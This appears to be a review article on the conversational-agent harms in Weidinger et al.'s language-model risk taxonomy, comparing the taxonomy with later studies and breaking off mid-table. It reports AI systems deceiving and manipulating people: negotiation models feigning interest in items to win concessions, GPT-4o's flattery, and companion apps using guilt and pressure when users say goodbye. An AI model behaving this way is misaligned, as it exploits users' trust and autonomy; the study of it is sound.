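# Human-computer interaction harms of conversational agents in Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy

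## What the 2021 and 2022 papers say about conversational agents

Human-computer interaction harms are harms that can arise because a computer system talks with the person using it. They are one of six areas in a taxonomy of the risks of language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what words come next. Laura Weidinger and 22 co-authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published the taxonomy in two versions. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) is a long report that describes 21 risks. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) is a shorter and partly rearranged version presented at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

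Weidinger et al. held horizon-scanning workshops in which DeepMind researchers from several disciplines tried to list existing and possible future problems with language models. They then checked for gaps by reading technical safety research, philosophy, gender studies, policy papers and news reports. Work on the 2021 report ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, when only a few research groups and application developers had access to the largest models.

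Five of the six areas cover discriminatory and toxic language, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, and environmental and economic harm. The other, listed fifth, covers conversational agents, meaning systems that engage a user in dialogue. A researcher can look for a slur, a leaked phone number or a false drug dosage by prompting a model and reading its output. Overreliance can't be detected this way, because the same sentence may be harmless to one reader and persuade another to put off seeing a doctor. Weidinger and colleagues therefore argued in 2022 that research on these effects has to analyse the interaction between user and model, using methods from the study of human-computer interaction. Malicious use also depends on what people do with a model, but it involves someone who intends harm, whereas a conversation may cause harm that nobody intended.

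### Three risks, then four

Weidinger et al. label each risk "observed" if there is already evidence of it in language models, or "anticipated" if there is no evidence yet but they judge it likely enough to merit attention. They expected anticipated risks to become observed ones over time.

The 2021 report has three entries on conversational agents. Manipulation appears only within the entry on user trust, where the heading in the body of the report includes "nudging or manipulation" but the overview table mentions only private information. In the 2022 paper, manipulation has its own entry.

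| Risk | 2021 report | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness leads to overreliance or unsafe use | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Exploitation of user trust to obtain private information | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Nudging, deception or manipulation | Within the entry on trust | Separate entry, anticipated |
| Stereotypes in the agent's gender or ethnic identity | Observed | Observed |

The stereotyping risk was labelled "observed" largely on evidence from commercial voice assistants, although Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that most existing dialogue tools did not run on language models. Experiments on older systems also supported the entries on overreliance and privacy, yet those were labelled "anticipated". The reason may be that a stereotype is visible in an assistant's design, as when a company gives it a woman's name and a submissive manner, whereas a claim about overreliance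 needs evidence of what users do.

### How each harm would come about

Weidinger and colleagues link overreliance to the use of natural language. People mostly use it with one another, so a system that uses it fluently can lead them to think it resembles a person in other ways too. They may credit it with empathy, rational judgement or a stable identity, and then trust it with tasks it is unfit for. In their invented example, a user who feels anxious and sad asks for a therapist or a friend. The agent replies that it is a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy and starts asking about the anxiety. The user might follow bad advice without checking it, or be let down when the system cannot help. The example is a little muddled because the reply also contains a false claim about qualifications, which could mislead even someone who did not anthropomorphise the agent.

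Weidinger et al. appeal to "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which people respond socially to a human-like system even though they know it is a machine. This idea supports the entry on overreliance in the 2021 paper and the one on manipulation in the 2022 paper. Google's People and AI Research group, which Weidinger et al. cite in both papers, warned that users who confuse an AI with a human being may disclose too much or rely on it too heavily, and urged designers to communicate clearly what the system is. Such a notice corrects a mistaken belief, but it would presumably do less about a reflex in people who already know the agent is a machine. The 2022 paper includes a more intrusive option, penalising or filtering outputs in which the agent refers to a "self".

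Anthropomorphism may also shift accountability from the company that built an agent to the agent itself. People who see the agent as having intentions and an identity may hold it responsible for what it produces.

The entry on trust concerns the information users disclose. In its invented dialogue, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the agent replies that it depends on the user's mood and asks, "How are you feeling today?" Nothing in this exchange is false or offensive, but harm would come later if the operator kept the answers and used them for surveillance or to create addictive applications.

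Weidinger and colleagues give two reasons why people might disclose so much to a conversational agent. They may trust a human-like agent as they would a person, or they may confide in it because it stands outside the social groups whose judgement they fear. The paper quotes Alison Darcy, founder of the mental health company Woebot, as saying that "when you remove the human, you remove the stigma entirely". This candour could help someone who needs care, but it also complicates design, because making an agent seem more mechanical might reduce misplaced trust while leaving people willing to tell it things they hide from their friends.

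The 2021 report treats nudging mainly as a way to extract more private information, since an agent could steer the conversation towards revealing topics. It uses Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's definition of a nudge as any feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. It also defines nudging more bluntly as using flaws in human judgement to influence behaviour. This is close to manipulation, which means influencing people through their biases or emotions instead of giving them reasons. The 2022 entry no longer ties nudging to private information. An agent trained towards any objective may learn to trigger people's well-known cognitive biases.

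Stereotyping causes harm in the fewest steps. In the report's example, a user called Jack asks an assistant called "Jannine" to book a table, and the reply is that his wish is her command. The name and manner present assisting as a woman's job. Weidinger et al. class this as a representational harm, meaning one done by stereotyping, misrepresenting or demeaning a social group. It does not depend on Jack trusting the system with anything.

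### The evidence the authors had

The main support for mindless anthropomorphism is Kim and Sundar's *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012), an experiment that varied whether a health website had a human-like agent and how interactive the site was. It tested whether visitors consciously attributed human qualities to the site or evaluated it in human terms without reflection. Kim and Sundar found evidence for the latter, with implications for how credible people judged the site's information to be. The 2021 report describes this as a finding about more human-like chatbots, which slightly overstates the result. The psychology is also less settled than either version of the taxonomy suggests. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) report that research on whether mindlessness or anthropomorphism drives social responses to technology has produced mixed findings, and they treat anthropomorphism as the more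 reflective process.

On disclosure, Weidinger et al. cite *Privacy concerns in chatbot interactions* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2020), a study first presented at a 2019 workshop. It compared a human-like chatbot with a machine-like one and with a website. People disclosed more to the human-like chatbot than to the machine-like one, and followed its recommendations more. Using statistical analysis, the researchers traced this to higher perceived anthropomorphism, which in turn lowered concern about privacy. Conscious attributions of humanness did not differ significantly between the three conditions, which fits Kim and Sundar's account.

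The human-like chatbot had no such advantage over the website, which participants perceived as equally high in anthropomorphism. Weidinger and colleagues report only the comparison between the two chatbots. The full result shows that a mechanical manner can make people more guarded, but it gives little reason to think that conversation itself leads people to disclose more than an ordinary web page does. A later experiment, *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, offers some support for the claim about manner. A human-like conversational style raised users' reported tendency to disclose, and that tendency was higher when the chatbot's appearance matched its style. Reported willingness to disclose is weaker evidence than actual disclosure.

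The evidence on manipulation comes from a bargaining game. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of online workers divided a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player had a private set of values for the items, adding up to ten points and chosen so that the two players could not both get the maximum. The researchers trained small neural networks to imitate these dialogues, then used two methods to raise their scores. With reinforcement learning, a model negotiated against a fixed copy of the imitation model, and training made replies that had earned points more likely. With "rollouts", the model generated ten candidate replies, simulated several ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the highest expected score.

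Some of the resulting models feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to them and later gave them up as concessions, a tactic nobody had programmed. In one game the model asked for everything except the ball, including four books that were worth nothing to it, then settled for the two hats. It scored ten out of ten and its human partner scored six. Lewis and colleagues point out that the human players had generally been honest, so a model that only imitated them was unlikely to produce a deceptive reply; the pressure to deceive came from the score. This seems to be the study's most useful point about conversational agents, because the same pressure exists wherever a misleading or flattering reply can raise the reward signal, the number that training pushes a model to increase. The obvious later example is GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that became notorious for flattery in 2025.

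The study is weak evidence about users, though. It covers a single game with explicit points, and the researchers told the human partners that they were dealing with other people, so it cannot show how people respond when they know they are dealing with a machine. Hard bargaining also made people less likely to agree. The models that combined both methods reached agreement with humans in 57.2 per cent of games, compared with 76.5 per cent for models that used imitation alone.

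None of these three experiments involved a large language model. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that there was little research on how people interact with powerful language agents, partly because researchers had limited access to them. It was fair to label these harms "anticipated" given the evidence available.

### What the taxonomy leaves out

Both versions exclude risks that depend on specific applications. The 2022 paper excludes psychotherapy chatbots, for example, and makes an exception only for general conversational agents. This is somewhat inconsistent with the 2021 report, which uses an imaginary therapist to illustrate overreliance. The report also leaves benefits for separate study, so readers cannot use its list alone to judge whether the comfort a lonely person takes from a chatbot is worth the risk.

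Neither version has an entry for emotional dependence, meaning a need for a chatbot's comfort or company that distresses users or crowds out other people. The authors did expect language models to make companionship agents more human-like. They come closest to discussing dependence in the 2021 report, where they compare conversational agents to recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or game for a user. They suggest that if developers optimise an agent for the same metrics, it may have the same effects. They cite research that found online video recommenders to "induce excessive use behaviour", and speculate that users of conversational agents might likewise come to feel that their time was not well spent, and be worse off for it.

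The 2022 paper omits this comparison and mentions only that private information could allow more effective recommendations of addictive applications. In that case, the user has trouble stopping the recommended application, not the conversation itself. The longer 2021 discussion is more useful for companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner.

### Later use and criticism

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) covers much of what was missing from the taxonomy. Weidinger and several others from the original team were among its authors. The paper is about assistants that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, and it has separate chapters on influence, anthropomorphism, appropriate relationships, trust, privacy and well-being. It argues that a relationship with an assistant should benefit the user, preserve the user's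 autonomy, and not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". This is a standard for judging a relationship, whereas the taxonomy listed possible harms. The word "unwarranted" is important because it implies that some attachment is acceptable.

Gabriel and colleagues want users to trust an assistant as much as it deserves and no more. Their chapter on well-being discusses how to define and measure it, which is necessary before testing the 2021 paper's guess about time not well spent. They also repeat the complaint about methods, arguing that existing evaluations focus almost exclusively on the model and can miss failures that appear only when people use it.

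*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger catalogue, a database led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that held 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks by March 2026. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues adapted their classification by subject from the 2022 taxonomy and kept human-computer interaction as one of seven domains. One half of the domain, "overreliance and unsafe use", now explicitly mentions emotional dependence and weakened social ties. The other half covers loss of human agency, for example when people delegate key decisions to AI systems. Unfair representation of social groups falls under discrimination instead. On manipulation, the description of overreliance refers to malicious actors who exploit a user's trust, whereas the 2022 paper also covered agents that learn to do so in pursuit of an objective.

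Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, consider taxonomies of this kind invaluable for mapping harms but "too broad" for assessing a particular product. For instance, false information may be a serious risk when a user asks about politics and a minor one when the user wants a story. They propose using risk cards instead. Each card is a short document on a single risk that records who may suffer which harm, the conditions under which the harm can occur, and a sample prompt with a harmful output.

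The objection is fair if someone uses the taxonomy as a checklist before launching a product. But Weidinger and colleagues called their taxonomy "merely a starting point", and Derczynski and colleagues still ask the writer of each risk card to place the risk within existing taxonomies, and name Weidinger's as one of the two they draw on. Risk cards also suit conversational harms less well than most other harms. A sample prompt and output can show a slur or a leaked address, but for the question about dinner, the sample would show a friendly reply. The card's writer would have to explain, under the conditions for harm, what may happen to someone who answers such questions every evening for a year.

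## Human-like chatbots and female voice assistants

In the taxonomy's account of overreliance, a human-like manner makes a system seem more competent, which leads users to trust it and then accept bad advice. Any one of these steps might not follow, even if the others do. For example, someone may find a chatbot friendly and quite human but still not believe what it says about tax law.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes anthropomorphic design, the human-like features a company builds into a system, from anthropomorphism, which is how users interpret the result. Companies control only the design.

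### Human-likeness, competence and trust

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human-like design leads people to anthropomorphise a chatbot and, in turn, to trust it. In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI and instructed the model not to claim human traits. Even so, almost 68 per cent of participants rated it somewhat or completely human-like, 90 per cent thought it at least somewhat intelligent, and 75 per cent rated it as conscious.

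The questionnaire may account for much of the figure for consciousness. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of people mentioned consciousness when answering an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32.1 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4 per cent) and how fast it replied (22.5 per cent). These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the answers and the two people who labelled a test sample often disagreed.

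The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. It varied two things independently, which gave four versions of the chatbot:

- **Design.** The human-like version had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), a human emoji and an informal tone, and its replies varied in speed and length. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and answered quickly and neutrally.
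- **Sociability.** The sociable version was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

People rated the version with both human-like features 0.386 points higher on a five-point "humanlike" scale than the version with neither. Each feature alone added about 0.2. But the features had no significant effect on how intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was.

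Trust did not rise overall either, whether measured by the survey or by a Trust Game played for money. Each participant received 100 points, convertible into money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot could return any part of the total. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions, and a statistical test ruled out all but a small difference. They did send more messages to the more human-like version.

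The results by country are more mixed. Brazilians who used a more human-like chatbot reported trusting it more, being more willing to use it again and being more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like design but a factual manner lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because each version had only about 100 users per country. The paper's abstract also overstates one result by reporting that human-like design increased anthropomorphism in all the countries sampled. The full human-like version had a significant effect on the main anthropomorphism rating in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. The Japanese result is therefore hard to read as a reaction against a chatbot that seemed too human.

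On this evidence, human-like design makes a chatbot seem somewhat more human, but on average people did not infer competence from a name and a warm manner, and they did not become more trusting. The design may still affect trust in some populations.

How far this counts against the taxonomy depends on how one reads its claim. Weidinger et al. were worried about fluent language itself, and all four versions were fluent because they ran on GPT-4o. The experiment shows the effect of adding an emoji and some warmth to a system that most people already find human-like and intelligent, but it can't show how much people already trusted the system because it was fluent. The Trust Game is also an odd measure here. The researchers told players that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, so the game tested whether players expected it to be generous, not whether they would believe what it told them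 about a drug.

The study was also limited to chats that lasted a few minutes and avoided sensitive subjects, with a model from August 2024. Someone who talks to a companion app every night is in a very different position. The researchers did the work at Google Research, and Google, which sells chatbots, benefits from their conclusion that designers have room to use human-like features in low-risk settings. However, they have published their data and code.

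*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that human-like cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on users' social responses, including trust, rapport and attitudes. The effect varied with the kind of cue and the task, which is compatible with no detectable change in trust after a chat about cooking.

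### Warmth and wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people accept bad advice from a chatbot. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. One question asked which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot answered a mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others had one that gave the same answers but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

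The odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer from the chatbot were about twice as high with the warm version, after adjustment for factors such as prior trust in chatbots. Yazan and colleagues stress that this effect was significant only for wrong answers. However, the estimate for correct answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth probably makes people more inclined to agree in general. Warmth did not change how often participants checked or significantly lower their accuracy. Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

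This gives some support to the taxonomy's worry, but nothing in the experiment suggests that people thought the warm chatbot more competent, which is a step in the taxonomy's explanation. When participants explained how they had decided what to believe, only seven mentioned the chatbot's manner, and four of those disliked it.

Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 for none. Those who already trusted chatbots checked less. More surprisingly, visits to ordinary websites did not predict better accuracy, whereas people who tended to consult other AI tools did better. I would give this result little weight, because the researchers had taken the wrong options from common misleading search results, which puts web search at a disadvantage. The sample may also be unusual, since many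 people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

A larger effect appears when an assistant argues its case. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about physics, probability and logic, then had them discuss five of the questions with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate model 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they could not tell from the conversations which model was accurate, and followed the wrong one 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38 per cent.

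Feedback helped less when people were already unsure. In the first experiment, participants had little confidence about the final question, and 61 per cent of those with the always-wrong model adopted its answer even after four corrected errors.

Jones and colleagues also found that conversing with people persuaded them substantially more than just stating the answer did. This fits the taxonomy's emphasis on dialogue better than the results of the experiments on names and emojis do. However, the finding may overstate the danger from an ordinary assistant, because the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

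### Automation bias

People also defer to machines that have no human-like features. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggested category was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The supposed product only gave a category from a standard scale and did not converse. Overreliance can therefore occur without anthropomorphism, and making chatbots more mechanical would not be enough to prevent it.

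Language models also give a fluent argument for what they recommend. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. These averages include the three cases where the advice was sound, so the loss on the other three was presumably much larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

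Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, either alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. They did not correct the model's mistakes.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
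|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% for the first listed | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors, but the last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. The ranked list stands out as the format to avoid, which is unexpected because doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so some of the 12-point gain must come from better advice. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the benefit of the reasoning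 was no longer significant.

The same table shows why doctors should not ignore the machine. Good advice improved their diagnoses, and a doctor who rejects it loses that improvement, which is called underreliance. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who judged a question too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its wrong answers, but they also rejected correct ones. As models get more accurate, blanket suspicion leads people to reject more correct answers, but the rare errors that remain may also become harder to notice.

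### Uncertainty, sources and feedback

Designers therefore need measures that specifically help people reject wrong advice. A warning that lowers trust in all advice may only replace the mistake of accepting wrong advice with that of rejecting correct advice.

One option is to have the model express doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Earlier research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that this can reduce reliance on a model's answers. It should be useful if the model expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong, but if it hedges every answer, people will presumably learn to ignore the hedges.

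Visible sources are more directly connected to accuracy because a reader can open them. The same summary reports that sources can help people reject incorrect answers, whereas explanations can increase reliance on an answer whether or not it is right. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence behind the links, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites a study in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the claim. Links can therefore make an answer look checked even if nobody has checked it.

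Quick feedback had the clearest effect in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but it is also the hardest to provide. Someone who asks about a diet or a career move may not learn the outcome for years, and even then will not know how much the advice contributed to it. Training users is more practical, and in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. However, planted errors still misled the doctors in Pakistan, who had taken a course.

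### Female assistants and White machines

Stereotyping is the only risk in this area that the taxonomy classes as "observed". The most specific evidence it cites for this risk is a study by Hwang and colleagues (2019) of five commercial voice assistants in South Korea. According to Weidinger and colleagues, all five had female voices and described themselves as beautiful, and their replies suggested intimacy and subordination. UNESCO made a similar complaint about Western products in its 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*, named after a reply Siri used to give to a sexist insult, and urged companies to stop making assistants female by default.

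On ethnicity, the taxonomy relies on Cave and Dihal, who argue that people tend to portray AI as White and as intelligent, professional or powerful. Such images supposedly reinforce an old racist association between whiteness and intelligence. Weidinger and colleagues describe this as evidence about non-linguistic systems, so it supports an entry on conversational agents only by analogy. They also mention a product that let users choose between virtual assistants called "Jake - White, Darnell - Black, Antonio - Hispanic".

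In 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English and began asking new users to choose a voice. OpenAI introduced selectable personalities for ChatGPT with GPT-5. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that such customisation has become mainstream. Their prototype let 60 people adjust a chatbot along eight dimensions of personality. They deliberately left out gender and other demographic traits because of the risk of stereotyping. One of the eight dimensions was subservience, which critics disliked in female assistants, so users could make the chatbot more subservient without making it female.

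Giving a chatbot a gender can bring stereotypes back. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025) tested versions of Meta's Llama model in the role of a romantic companion. In the part of the experiment on controlling behaviour, all the models except Llama 3 70b picked more stereotypically female emotions with a female persona than with none. In one version of the test, models with a male persona picked anger more often than the others did. The word "female" in the instructions was enough to produce the female stereotypes, without a designer writing a submissive script as someone presumably did for the older voice assistants.

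The studies described here examined products or models' outputs, so they are good evidence that stereotyped personas exist, but not that these personas change how people think about women or treat them. To show that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to assistants with different personas, preferably for months, and then measure their behaviour towards other people. The label "observed" is fair for the portrayal, if one accepts that demeaning a group is wrong regardless of its effects. The further claim that female assistants teach users to see women as servants is plausible, but these studies did not test it.

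There is some evidence that an ethnic persona affects how people judge the agent itself. *Finding A Voice* (2025) asked speakers of African American English to evaluate chatbots that used either that dialect or standard American English. They favoured a spoken chatbot with an African American voice and subtle features of the dialect, but rated text chatbots in the dialect poorly. The same identity can apparently be welcome in one medium and not in another, so it is difficult to say in general whether such personas are respectful.

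### Changing the voice, filtering the self

Weidinger and colleagues suggest giving assistants non-gendered voices, or many different ones. Either change would break the link between the role of assistant and one gender, and the case for it doesn't depend on proving that the portrayal affects attitudes. A non-gendered voice addresses gender more thoroughly, but using one everywhere would also remove the African American voice that users in *Finding A Voice* preferred. Offering a variety of voices keeps that choice open, but it can also reduce an ethnic group to a name on a list, as the menu of Jake, Darnell and Antonio shows. Neither option changes what assistants say, so the South Korean assistants would have been little better with a neutral voice if they had still called themselves beautiful.

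A narrow version of the taxonomy's proposed filter on what an assistant says about itself seems sensible. It could stop the assistant from claiming a body, a gender or a professional qualification that it does not have. But it would probably do little to prevent anthropomorphism. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told their chatbot not to claim human characteristics, and two thirds of people still found it human-like, mostly because of how it conversed. A broader filter that removed the word "I" might do harm, because "I'm not sure" is one of the few phrases that researchers have found to make people rely less on a chatbot's answers.

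## Companion apps: disclosure, dependence and the difficulty of leaving

Users of companion apps choose a persona for the chatbot, and the app keeps details from earlier conversations so that the persona seems to know them. Replika, made by the American company Luka, offers a single companion that can act as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Character.AI hosts millions of characters created by its users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) puts Character.AI's active users at 28 million and Replika's at 2.5 million. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to earlier research described in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

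These apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Longer chats directly increase advertising revenue. Subscribers pay the same however long they chat, but they will probably cancel if they lose the habit. Either way, the company has a reason to keep people talking. Weidinger and colleagues had this incentive in mind in 2021 when they compared conversational agents to video recommenders.

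### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for this incentive when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges it sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none of these tactics. It focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

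The paper's abstract describes "1,200 real farewells" and a rate of 37 per cent. Both are misleading, because a language model played the user and the percentage leaves out Flourish, one of the six apps. Including Flourish would lower the rate to 31 per cent. The first version of the paper gave 43 per cent. The main text of the current version does not explain the change, and its closing discussion still gives the rate as "nearly half".

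Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave. It is weaker evidence that the other apps behave as they do because of revenue, since it differs from them in purpose as well as business model. PolyBuzz and Talkie carry advertising and had the highest rates, but Chai also carries advertising and had the lowest of the five. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers instructed the models to reply this way or the models learned to do so in training. On the apps with many characters, the researchers chose at random from popular ones, so some of the possessive replies may have come from characters that users like for being possessive.

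Three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults tested whether such replies work. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. The researchers then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. A later experiment showed other people the same manipulative replies and a slightly different neutral one, and asked whether they would stop using an app that sent them.

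| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent after it | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
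| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The hint drew the most further messages. After Jessie said, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", people sent 3.6 more messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. The delay was less than a minute and a half. This result is the source of the widely reported finding that manipulation raises engagement up to 14 times. The multiple is large mainly because people sent almost nothing after a neutral goodbye.

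Some of this effect may come from how conversation ordinarily works, since the neutral reply closed the exchange and the hint invited a response. The experiment did not test a friendly, non-manipulative reply that also invited one. The reasons people stayed are harder to explain this way. Statistical analysis traced the extra engagement to curiosity after the hint and to anger across all the tactics, though anger led people to send more messages without spending more time. Enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three quarters of these people had repeated that they wanted to leave.

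The hint also does not seem to put users off, as guilt and restraint do. People who saw it were no more likely than the neutral group to say they would quit the app or complain about it. Competition may therefore eliminate the crudest replies and leave the most effective one. Users still have some defence. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

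Apps can use the tactic only when someone says goodbye. People did so in 11.5 per cent of chats on Flourish and 23.2 per cent on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, but in more than half of the longest conversations. The most engaged users therefore encounter it most often.

De Freitas has since proposed that these replies exploit an urge to care for something that seems to be in distress. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) draws a similar comparison with the Tamagotchi, a toy pet that demands attention. The experiment with Jessie gives this theory little support, since guilt explained none of the extra engagement and "I exist solely for you" was among the least effective replies. But participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and someone who has talked to the same companion for a year may well feel more responsible for it.

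### What happened to Replika's conversations

Weidinger et al. also predicted that people would confide in conversational agents and that operators might exploit what users told them. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, examined how Replika handled what its users disclosed. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, and Luka blocked the app in Italy.

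Luka told the Garante that it used conversations to keep the chat going, with the help of stored profile details, topics and preferences, and to improve its language model. It denied using them for advertising. To improve the model, it collected users' reactions to messages, their ratings of conversations and short snippets of the surrounding text, then removed names, addresses and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets. Luka said that it therefore did not use personal data to develop the model. But even without names, a few lines about an illness or an affair could identify the writer to someone who knows the story.

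Luka also argued that users who volunteer sensitive information have given explicit consent to its use. If the taxonomy is right that a human-like manner encourages people to confide, that manner would also produce more of this supposed consent.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), its final decision, assessed the service as it stood on 2 February 2023 and found three main failings:

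- **Legal basis.** Luka had not identified which legal ground justified each use of personal data, including use for developing its model.
- **Privacy policy.** The policy was available only in English, did not say how long Luka kept data and did not make clear that the service was for adults.
- **Age checks.** The app asked for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who said they were children.

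The Garante's *AI* (2025), a press release, gives the fine as €5 million. Luka's appeal was still pending in May 2026.

The Garante did not find a breach of the rules on children's consent, because Luka did not offer Replika to children, even though nothing kept them out. It left the question of whether Luka had valid legal grounds for running the chatbot and training the model to a separate investigation. The violations it established did not include Replika coaxing secrets out of people or Luka exploiting them. The case therefore shows that people confided in a company that had not properly told them what it would do with their data, which is only part of the harm that Weidinger and colleagues predicted.

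### Loneliness and dependence

Companion apps relieve loneliness for a while. De Freitas summarises experiments by his own group in which talking to one helped more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief recurred during a week of daily use but did not build up. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

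Three studies followed people for longer. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of ChatGPT, and Guingrich and Graziano (2025) ran one of a companion chatbot. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* (2026).

| | Fang and colleagues | Guingrich and Graziano | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 981 | 183 | 1,182, of whom 439 returned |
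| Duration | Four weeks | 21 days | About 12 months |
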